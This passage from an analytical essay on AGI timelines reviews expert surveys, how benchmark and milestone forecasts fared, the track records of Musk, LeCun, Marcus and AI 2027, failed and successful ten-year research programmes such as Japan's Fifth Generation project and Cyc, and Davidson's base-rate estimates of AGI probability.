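AI Impacts also removed duplicates and doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median predicted date in public statements made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Surveys of similar people give dates roughly a decade later than public statements, probably because people with surprising views are more eager to announce them. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the predictions come from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists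 from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The database is therefore better evidence about those people than about experts in general.

The comparison with failed predictions is also flawed, because long-range predictions haven't had time to fail. Suppose that in both 1980 and 2000, three people predict AI in 10, 20 and 40 years. By 2012, the failed predictions are the 10-year and 20-year ones from 1980 and the 10-year one from 2000. Their average is about 13 years, while the average of all six is about 23. Failed predictions should be shorter than the rest even if forecasters never change their habits, so a match between the two groups doesn't show that recent predictors are repeating old mistakes.

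Predicting that AI is 20 years away, decade after decade, isn't necessarily foolish either. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always give a median of 20 years. But in 1960, this forecaster would have put the chance of 66 years without AI at about 10%, so a sensible person would have lowered the yearly figure along the way, at least until new evidence appeared.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish, independently of their data, between progress that comes from grind, meaning a lot of work and money, and progress that comes from insight. Managers can predict grind fairly well, but insight is much harder to predict. They point out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a major problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. LeCun says that his programme needs conceptual breakthroughs, so his ten-year horizon is a forecast about insight and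 deserves a wide margin of error. Language-model companies mostly forecast grind, but they first have to show that grind is enough to reach AGI.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times. Two of the questions are when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines could take over every occupation. The table gives the median dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the dates for tasks and the latest date for occupations.

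| Survey | Every task | Years ahead | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the last round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 21 months after the researchers answered. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% led to a response. Its staff think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at conferences.

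If forecasters use everything they know, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. The median for tasks has moved earlier three times in a row, which suggests that researchers may be revising too little each time. With only three moves this is weak evidence, since the same thing would happen by luck one time in eight. Each year without AGI should normally push the forecast date later. A forecaster who had a 45-year median in 2016 and thought the chance was the same every year would have answered 2069 by the end of 2024. Researchers answered 2042, so their views changed by more than the shift in dates suggests.

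Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts kept nearly all the questions the same in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so rewording can't explain the change. But it invited a wider group of researchers in the later rounds, which may explain some of it.

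The occupation column is a reason not to take any single date seriously. Between 2016 and 2022, its median moved 28 years later while the median for tasks moved two years earlier, so the two can't both be good measures of the same progress. The medians were still 56 years apart in the latest round, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the form of the question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. The five-year change between the last two surveys is smaller than this effect.

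Nobody can score forecasts of AGI itself yet, but some of the forecasts researchers made in 2016 about smaller milestones can be checked. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared them with what had happened by 2023. Researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as ones that sort a list, by 2026, and it did so in 2021. They also expected AI to give good answers to open-ended factual questions by 2026, and it did so in 2022. But they expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, and AI to beat human novices at half of Atari's video games after only 20 minutes of play by 2021, and neither had happened by 2023.

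The milestones that came earlier than forecast involve text and code, while the late ones involve physical skill or learning from little experience, as we would expect from LeCun's argument. One exception is that AI was about a year late at answering factual questions better than an expert. The list is still useful evidence because it dates from 2016, so the milestones couldn't have been chosen to suit a debate about language models.

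*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave several new milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028, including building from scratch a website that takes payments, and downloading a language model and training it further without help. Agents that complete half of METR's 12-hour software tasks can probably do both, which would mean that programming has again advanced faster than forecast.

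### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of test scores are easier to judge than forecasts of when AGI will arrive because they give a number and a deadline. The results also come soon enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes, which Armstrong and Sotala list among the conditions for good expert judgement.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest with prizes. Forecasters had to predict, among other things, the best scores by the end of June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They predicted about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50% and 67.5%. They had not expected models to pass 50% on MATH until 2025.

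The miss on MATH depended on a single system. At the very end of June, Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its working, and its developers sampled many answers and took the most common one. Before Minerva, the best published score was about 7%, so the same forecast would have looked slightly optimistic if the deadline had been a month earlier. Forecasters had extended a slow trend, but a few new techniques sped up progress. On the contest's question about images altered to fool a classifier, progress was slower than they had predicted.

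The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022 with specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal performance by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school pupils. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score, where lower is better, was therefore 0.95 and the AI specialists' was 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

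The same thing happened with the tournament's questions on MATH, MMLU and a test of reading long texts. Across these three questions and the olympiad one, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Progress in language models drove all four results, so the forecasting errors aren't independent.

Writers at the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that most experts had not expected the language models of 2022 and 2023. Before then, forecasts showed no clear tendency to be too slow. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. It cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of a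 bias towards faster progress. Forecasters don't have a fixed bias that readers can correct for.

Later forecasts had mixed accuracy. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, by the end of 2024 OpenAI's o3 had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI reported a score of 24% for an early version of o3, but Epoch AI later measured only about 10% for the released version.

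In AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts*, forecasters expected models to close most of the gap to the best humans during 2025 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. This optimism looked reasonable because by May models had already beaten the median human expert, at least with a total time budget of 32 hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and people with strong forecasting records. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best 2026 score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that results had outpaced most panellists' near-term expectations, so many experts were still underestimating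 the pace of progress in programming three years after the olympiad forecasts.

Dividing the expected wait by the actual wait puts these forecasts on one scale. A result above 1 means progress was faster than forecast.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Speed relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion (Simon, 1957) | 10 years | 40 years | 0.25 |
| Fold laundry (researchers, 2016) | 5.5 years | Over 7 years | Under 0.8 |
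| Write simple programs (researchers, 2016) | 10 years | 5 years | 2 |
| Half of MATH (contest, 2021) | About 4 years | 11 months | Over 4 |
| Olympiad gold (specialists, 2022) | 8 years | 3 years | 2.7 |
| Olympiad gold (superforecasters, 2022) | 13 years | 3 years | 4.3 |

The scale is biased towards fast progress because the final wait for an event that hasn't happened yet is unknown. If no robot folds laundry to the required standard until 2030, the figure for that task will fall to about 0.4.

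### Scoring LeCun, Marcus, Musk and AI 2027

To compare individuals fairly, this section applies the same rule to both sides. A claim counts only if a stranger could check it and either its deadline has passed or an event has already refuted it.

| Person | Claim | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | 2016 | Wrong |
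| Musk | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | 2019 | Wrong |
| Musk | AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | 2020 | Wrong |
| Musk | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | 2024 | Wrong |
| LeCun | No model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table | January 2022 | Wrong |
| Marcus | No AGI in 2025 | January 2025 | Right |
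| Marcus | No system will do more than four of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks by the end of 2025 | January 2025 | Probably right |

Musk has the worst record. Even if he meant each claim to be only 70% likely, the chance of all four failing would be under 1% if they were independent. They aren't quite independent, since two concern Tesla's cars and two concern AI in general, but his dates for AI still deserve very little weight. Any definition of "smarter" loose enough to make his last claim true would also mean that chess programs had met the standard decades earlier.

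LeCun's claim had no deadline, but it was strong enough to refute: he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this fact about tables, because no text explains it. By 2023 ordinary chatbots answered the question correctly. Transcripts of the interview might have been in their training data, but the models also answered unpublished versions of the question. LeCun had underestimated how much physical knowledge people put into text. This counts against his judgement of what language models can learn, but not against his tests with robots and cars, which no machine has passed.

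Marcus's two successes were easy predictions. Hardly any forecaster gave AGI a large chance of arriving in 2025, so being right about that doesn't set him apart. Much of his best-known criticism describes current models rather than predicting what later ones will do. When he shows that a model gives a silly answer, he can be right even if the next model answers correctly. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared a year before GPT-4 and looks bad in hindsight, but it set no test that could settle whether it was right.

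Marcus has also made a bet with a deadline, which is more useful. If AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks he chose with Miles Brundage by the end of 2027, he will give $2,000 to charity. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, the bet is fair to Brundage only if he is at least 91% confident of winning. It is also too early to judge LeCun's forecast that language models will lose their central place within three to five years of January 2025.

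*AI 2027* contains far more checkable detail than any of these claims. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month scenario. In March 2027, the scenario's leading company has AI that can do all the coding its best engineers do, faster and more cheaply, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Many readers thought this absurd.

AI 2027 predicted that a model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software, by mid-2025. The best model that August scored about 75%. When the AI 2027 team graded its scenario, it first estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace it had predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario was too optimistic, but its error was much smaller than Simon's about chess, and smaller than the superforecasters' error in the other direction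 about the olympiad.

AI 2027 placed its coding milestone 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the milestone would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028; at 75%, it would arrive around November 2027. These estimates assume a constant pace, but the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. A company could match the slow early progress and never reach the rapid progress that comes later. The forecasters also chose which measures to grade, though they published a result that was unflattering to them. They had presented 2027 as the most likely single year, not as their median, so a somewhat slower pace fits their beliefs better than it fits the title.

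The rule is harder on optimists than on sceptics because optimists give more dates. Musk could be wrong four times because he made four dated claims, while a sceptic who says only that something is missing gives no date to check. This is a reason to give sceptics less credit for a good record, but not a reason to judge Musk's record more favourably.

### From test scores to AGI

Errors in past forecasts of test results don't justify moving every AGI date earlier, because a system can pass a test without having the ability the test was supposed to measure. Many early AI researchers believed that a program that captured the essence of great chess playing would contain the core of human intellect. Computers became the best chess players by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and the programs could do nothing else. Simon was too optimistic about how soon computers would master chess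 and about what that success would mean.

Modern language models are much more general than a chess program, so their successes are stronger evidence of progress toward AGI. But benchmarks cover only selected tasks, which developers can train for and a computer can usually mark. The record of benchmark forecasts is useful for predicting results on the next benchmark, and probably for predicting progress in programming and mathematics more generally, but it gives little guidance about how soon a robot will be able to work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

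Famous forecasts are also a poor sample, because people remember the ones that were bold and wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analysed five well-known cases, including Dreyfus's critique and Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. Such cases can show why a prediction failed, but not how often predictions fail. The 1972 survey, which almost nobody quotes, is better evidence of what researchers expected.

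Even a complete collection of old forecasts would be hard to use. For Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser looked at past forecasts covering ten years or more in many fields. He found that most were too vague to judge and few came with probabilities. In most cases he also had no simple forecasting method to compare them with, so he couldn't tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult to make. LeCun's "years if not a decade" is also vague, gives no probability, and has no simple method to compare it with.

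Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, and waiting for more to resolve will only partly fix this. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and another gives it 10%. If AGI arrives by then, the result favours the first forecaster by five to one. If it doesn't, the result favours the second by only 1.8 to one, because the first also gave a 50% chance that it wouldn't. Someone who began by trusting them equally should then give the second forecaster's view a weight of only 64%.

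## How have ten-year research programmes fared against incremental engineering?

Nobody can judge LeCun's ten-year horizon yet, but other researchers have set similarly ambitious goals with deadlines of about ten years. Several of the best-known programmes failed. Incremental engineering often made their methods obsolete in the meantime, though it seldom reached their goals by the deadline either.

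### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. In *Report*, a review written as the project ended, Shapiro (1992) recalled that the planners wanted machines for "Knowledge Information Processing", which they expected to be the main use of computers in the next decade. They also wanted to show that Japan could do original research as well as exploit imported ideas. According to San José State University, the operating system was supposed to work out what the user wanted and do it.

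The engineers based their work on logic programming. In Prolog, the language the project chose, a programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer searches for an answer that follows from them. In most other languages, the programmer lists the steps the computer should take. Given that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and a rule defining a grandmother, a computer running Prolog can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. Harder questions need thousands of such inferences, so the engineers designed machines in which many processors searched at once.

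*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. After inflation, that cost is roughly what AMI Labs raised in a single round.

In June 1992 the New York Times reported that Japan's Fifth Generation project was "fizzling to a close". Its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said people had once criticised it as reckless and now criticised it for missing its grand goals. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, thought the economic impact so far was "probably close to zero", though he considered this the wrong test for basic research and expected the impact to become enormous in the long run. He credited the project with showing that logic could be one framework for designing both machines and software. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success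 of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, valued the planning most and found the 1982 plan as relevant as ever. More than thirty years later, logic programming is still a specialist tool, so Bibel's long-run forecast hasn't come true.

The project's hardware had to compete with general-purpose chips. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* reports that customers ignored the machine, even in Japan, and that the ministry drew little interest when it gave the software away. Intel's 80286, released in the year the project began, had about 134,000 transistors, and the 1993 Pentium had about 3.1 million. Millions of customers paid for each improvement in general-purpose chips, but a specialised reasoning machine had very few buyers to justify a new design.

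But faster chips didn't produce a computer that could work out what its user wanted. The first product to do this reasonably well for ordinary requests was arguably ChatGPT, in 2022, 40 years after the project started. ChatGPT used a neural network instead of hand-written logic.

### Three more programmes that missed

The Fifth Generation project alarmed the United States, and in 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. In 1985 the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at little more than walking pace. It got faster, but shadows and mud could still cause errors in its vision software. A new head of DARPA's computing office cut the AI work in 1987,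 and the agency later shifted more of its effort to high-performance computing.

DARPA later claimed that a logistics program used in the 1991 Gulf War had repaid all the agency's AI spending to date. But driverless vehicles didn't complete a long desert course until 2005, and Waymo's public taxi service followed in 2020.

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in Texas in 1984 to give a computer common sense by writing it down as rules, such as "people have one body" and "things fall when nothing supports them". In 1986 he estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, and he hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. By 2017 it had more than 24 million rules and other statements, nearly a hundred times the estimate, and people were still adding more.

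Cyc ran into trouble partly because almost every rule needs exceptions. In one well-known case, it had a rule that people have no electrical parts and was given a story about a man named Fred using an electric razor. It treated Fred and his razor as one object and generated a question about whether he was still a person while shaving. Language models later learned most of this kind of knowledge from text that nobody had written to teach it.

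In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a conference that scientists could build a detailed artificial human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of its largest research programmes, and it eventually cost about €600 million. In 2015 Markram's group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's brain, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. By then hundreds of neuroscientists had signed a letter criticising the project's aims and management, and its governing board had removed Markram from the leadership. The project ended in 2023 with useful brain atlases and shared software, but without a simulated human brain. Nobody else has built one either, so no other approach has overtaken the project.

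### Programmes that reached their goals

The Human Genome Project shows that a long programme can keep to its schedule. It began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion, or about a dollar a letter. Sequencing then cost several dollars a letter, so the project could succeed only if sequencing became much cheaper. Better chemistry, more automation and faster machines brought the cost down. Competition also helped after Celera, a private company, announced in 1998 that it would finish first. The public project declared the genome complete in 2003, two years early, with about 8% of it still missing. Other scientists filled in the rest by 2022.

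In this case, incremental engineering was part of the plan. The scientists already had a working method, knew how many letters were left, and could measure the cost of each letter.

Speech recognition had a similar start. In 1971 DARPA gave several teams five years to build a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes the competition as being between methods that used human knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract, and newer statistical methods that did much more computation. Sutton counts it as a win for the statistical methods, although Harpy still relied on a hand-written grammar. The statistical methods took over during the next decade or so.

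A statistical recogniser doesn't need a theory of grammar. For a recorded sound A, it looks for the words W that make this product largest:

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is how likely the words are to produce that sound, and the second is how often people say them. Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" slightly better than "recognise speech", with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.5. If people say "recognise speech" 100 times as often, the product of its two factors is more than 80 times as high. Engineers estimated both factors by counting examples, and they called the second one a language model. Today's language models descend from this work, so the approach LeCun is arguing against has already beaten one research programme that had a deeper theory.

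But LeCun has also been on the winning side of such a contest. Neural networks were out of fashion for most of the time between 1969 and 2012, and he worked on them for much of it. In the late 1980s he built networks that read handwritten digits, and banks later used his group's systems to read cheques, but most AI researchers preferred other methods. In LeCun and Manyika, he recalls that he, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio tried to revive interest about fifteen years ago and rebranded the field as "deep learning". In 2012 a network designed by Hinton's students made errors on 15% of the images in a major recognition contest, compared with 26% for the next-best entry.

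After decades of waiting, neural networks were adopted quickly. LeCun says that nearly every mobile speech recogniser used one within 18 months of the first papers on deep learning for speech. Anyone who judged the programme by its results in 2010 would have badly underrated it. Its success also relied on engineers outside the programme, since the 2012 network ran on two graphics cards made for video games.

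LeCun's forecast of this success was partly wrong. He had long argued, correctly, that networks should learn by predicting parts of their input, but he expected the breakthrough to come from video. When it came from text instead, he had already worked on video for at least ten years. Counting from that early work, his attempt to teach machines about the world through video is roughly twenty years old, so the ten-year horizon would extend a long-running effort.

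### What the cases have in common

| Programme | Goal | Stated horizon | Cost | Position at the deadline | What overtook or helped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (1982) | Computers that reason | 10 years | ¥54 billion | Prototypes with almost no commercial use | Ordinary chips, then language models |
| Strategic Computing (1983) | Self-driving vehicle and military assistants | 10 years | About $1 billion | Useful parts, but no machine intelligence | Cheaper chips and machine learning |
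| Cyc (1984) | Common sense from written rules | About 10 years | Over 1,000 person-years by 2017 | Unable to learn the rest by reading | Language models |
| Brain simulation (2009, EU project from 2013) | A simulated human brain | 10 years | About €600 million | A small piece of rat brain, later atlases and software | Nothing yet |
| Human Genome Project (1990) | The sequence of human DNA | 15 years | About $3 billion | Finished two years early, with gaps | Cheaper sequencing helped it |
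| DARPA speech programme (1971) | Connected speech, 1,000 words | 5 years | About $15 million | Met its target | Statistical methods, then neural networks |
| Neural networks (1950s) | Machines that learn | None | Unknown | No deadline | Large data sets and gaming chips helped them |

The cases in the table are hand-picked, so they can't show how often ten-year programmes succeed. They are famous either for succeeding or for failing, and a list like this is unlikely to include a modest programme that half-succeeded. Adding the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, would make the record look better.

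The three failures also aren't independent. The United States started Strategic Computing largely because of the Fifth Generation project, and Lenat built Cyc at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to the same Japanese competition. All three projects relied heavily on hand-written rules, so together they are closer to a single test of that approach than to three separate tests of ten-year programmes.

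By a generous standard, the goals of these three programmes each took nearly 40 years to achieve: conversation with a computer by 2022, driverless taxis by 2020, and broad common-sense knowledge by about 2023. All three achievements relied heavily on neural networks. At the ten-year deadline, neither the programmes nor their competitors had succeeded. By 1992, better chips had overtaken one programme but had not achieved its goal.

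The two programmes that met their targets already had methods that partly worked, and their targets were measurable. World-model research only partly meets this standard. Researchers can train larger models and predict how much the error will fall, but nobody has a working method for discovering several levels of abstraction. Language-model companies look more like the genome project because they have a method that keeps improving. However, the genome scientists knew they needed three billion letters, while nobody knows how much improvement would turn a language model into human-level AI.

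### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton, whose Alberta Plan is also a ten-year programme, has a general explanation for results like these. He argues that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but later stops bringing improvements and may even get in the way. He thinks the breakthrough eventually comes from people who use more computing power for search and learning, the two general methods that can make use of almost any amount of it.

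His examples include chess, where researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game lost to a program based on massive search, and Go, where much the same happened 20 years later. In computer vision, researchers once told programs to look for edges and simple shapes; later, neural networks learned what to look for.

The explanation depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. Suppose a team spends years adding expert knowledge that makes a program as good as a simpler one with ten times the computing power. If the price of computing halves every two years, a rival can match it for the same money in less than seven years by buying newer machines. If companies also spend more each year, so that the computing power behind the best systems grows fourfold annually, the advantage lasts about 20 months. A ten-year programme therefore needs an idea that still helps when everybody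 has far more computing power.

Supporters of language models think the lesson favours them. In the 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel told Sutton that people use his essay to justify scaling up these models, because they are the only method anyone has found for turning enormous amounts of computing power into knowledge of the world.

Sutton disagreed. He said that language models use massive computation but also build in human knowledge, because people wrote the text they learn from. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to do better and replace them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. Such systems wouldn't run out of data the way a model trained on the internet might.

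Patel asked why a company couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton granted that this need not fail in principle, but said that in practice it always has. He speculated that people become locked into the approach based on human knowledge.

Go is a good test of Sutton's answer because both approaches worked. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In 2017 a version that started without any human games became much stronger. So Sutton was right about which method would work better in the end, but the system that started from human knowledge reached superhuman play more than a year earlier. If AI develops in the same way, language models could reach human level first and be overtaken by a better method soon afterwards.

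How Sutton's lesson applies to LeCun depends on what counts as built-in knowledge. Sutton warns against building in simple ideas about space and objects, and a JEPA avoids this by learning its own encodings. But LeCun's full design also has six modules chosen by a person, and some cost functions that training can't change. Built-in structure isn't always a mistake. LeCun's early networks used convolution, which assumes that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image, and Sutton lists it among the few built-in ideas that modern vision systems kept. Nobody can tell in advance whether later systems will keep a JEPA's assumptions, as they kept convolution, or drop them, as they dropped hand-written grammar rules.

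More computing power also doesn't help much where data is scarce, as in robotics. Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and didn't have to apply to the next 70. The lesson can help us guess which kind of method will win, but not when it will happen.

### A base rate from seventy years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimates when AGI will arrive without judging any particular method. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and who hears only how much effort the field is making and that AGI doesn't exist yet. He then asks how likely this person should think AGI is in the next few years.

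The simplest method, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success and starts by assuming that every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). With 64 years of failure up to 2020, this gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021 and about 20% for the whole period from 2021 to 2036.

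Davidson rejects this answer because it implies that AGI research had a 50% chance of succeeding in its first year, 1956, and a 91% chance of succeeding within its first ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The answer also depends on whether time is counted in months or years. He therefore replaces the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, 1/N, which people choose by looking at comparable projects.

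In his preferred version, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance of failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If the next year also fails, n goes up by one, so the chance of another failure is (N + n)/(N + n + 1). The chance of failing for m years in a row is the product of m such fractions:

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

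Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

P = m/(N + n + m − 1)

By late 2026 the field has had 70 years without AGI, at least on Davidson's definition. The formula gives a probability of AGI in the next ten years of 2.6% (10/379) if N is 300 and 5.6% (10/179) if N is 100.

Past failure has little effect on these results. With N at 300, seventy failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who expected the work to take centuries isn't surprised that it has taken decades. A low forecast therefore comes mostly from the choice of N.

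If the framework counts calendar years, 70 years of failure also cap the chance of AGI in the next ten years at 12.5%, however easy AGI seemed in 1956. Getting a higher figure from this framework requires starting the clock later or counting something other than years.

### Counting researchers and computing power

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and machines than a year in the 1960s, so Davidson's second version counts each 1% increase in the total work researchers have done as one attempt. He took 4.3% a year as normal growth for a research field, based on American research as a whole. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, so each year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. This also increases the number of past failures, but the chance of AGI in the next ten years still rises from 2.6% to about 5% with N at 300.

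His third version counts growth in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. To compare this with research effort, he used a well-known image-recognition test, on which better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 44 in seven years. That equals five or six doublings of computing power, in a period when total research effort would have doubled about once. If five doublings of computing power count as one doubling of research effort, each doubling of computing power is worth about 3.3 ordinary years.

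Davidson started with the computing power that a dollar could buy in 1956. Reaching the amount used to train GPT-3 in 2020 took about 59 doublings. The table shows the chance of AGI in the next ten years, assuming that the largest training run has grown a thousandfold since GPT-3, which is ten more doublings. The same conversion reproduces Davidson's own figures for 2036 to within about one percentage point.

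| What counts as an attempt | First-year chance 1/300 | First-year chance 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Years since 1956 | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| Years since 2000 | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Growth in research effort | 5% | 8% |
| Computing power that doubles every year | 6% | 9% |
| Computing power that grows fourfold every year | 11% | 17% |

The second row starts in 2000 because Davidson thinks computers comparable to the brain first became affordable around then, so earlier failures might mean little. The last two rows depend heavily on future spending. Davidson's cautious assumption in 2021 was that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. But fourfold growth every year for another ten years would mean a millionfold increase, and it is hard to imagine companies paying for that unless AI earns enormous sums.

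Davidson's central estimates for the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% when counting years, 8% when counting researchers and 15% when counting computing power. He combined the three, allowed for the chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about 8%. Other plausible choices gave 1% to 18%.

He also treated AGI as several separate achievements that are all required, which is closer to how LeCun describes the problem. If the chance of success in the first 100 years stays the same, this slightly raises the estimate for 2036, because it makes success less likely in the early years and more likely later. But the calculation makes no assumption about how many achievements are still missing. LeCun thinks several are, so anyone who accepts his list should give a lower estimate.

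### Choosing what to compare AGI with

The value of N comes from a reference class, a group of past cases that seem comparable to AGI. Davidson looked at technologies that established scientific fields were trying to build. His 11 successful examples had taken a median of 75 years, but they left out failed attempts, so he allowed first-year chances from 1/3000 to 1/50. These give a 0.3% to 7.8% chance of AGI in the next ten years. Famous mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any year, which gives 4% over the same period. He had the best data for the conjectures but thought they were the least relevant comparison.

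The same problem affects the cases in this section, because the estimate depends on which ones are counted. After s successes in k attempts, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (s + 1)/(k + 2). If the comparison group is the four ambitious programmes that failed, that chance is 1/6, or 17%. Adding the Human Genome Project raises it to 29%, and adding the speech programme as well raises it to 38%. If the three failures of the 1980s are then counted as one, it rises to 50%. None of these numbers is a good estimate of LeCun's chances.

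A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 explanation of Davidson's method, went further and called the method useless, objecting that AI research had no clear first attempt and that no sensible probability could be attached to one. Davidson regards dividing research into separate attempts as a simplification. He argues that his results depend much more on the chosen inputs, and that other models with similar inputs give similar answers. That is a fair defence of the formula, but the inputs remain a matter of judgement.

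The method also ignores how close researchers seem to be to AGI, which Davidson lists as a weakness. It would give the same answer whether the best AI system in 2026 could barely play draughts or could do half of a software engineer's work. To move from 5.6% to 50%, someone must think the evidence since 1956 is about 17 times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it isn't. For someone who starts at 2.6%, the evidence must be about 37 times as likely.

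## What do forecasters say now, and why do they disagree?

Unlike Davidson's base rates, most forecasts depend on a judgement of how close AI is to human level. Forecasts made between October 2025 and November 2026 give dates from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) for 2027. A company with a SAR would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. The update also forecasts top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which would beat the best human experts at virtually every task and could do all white-collar work.

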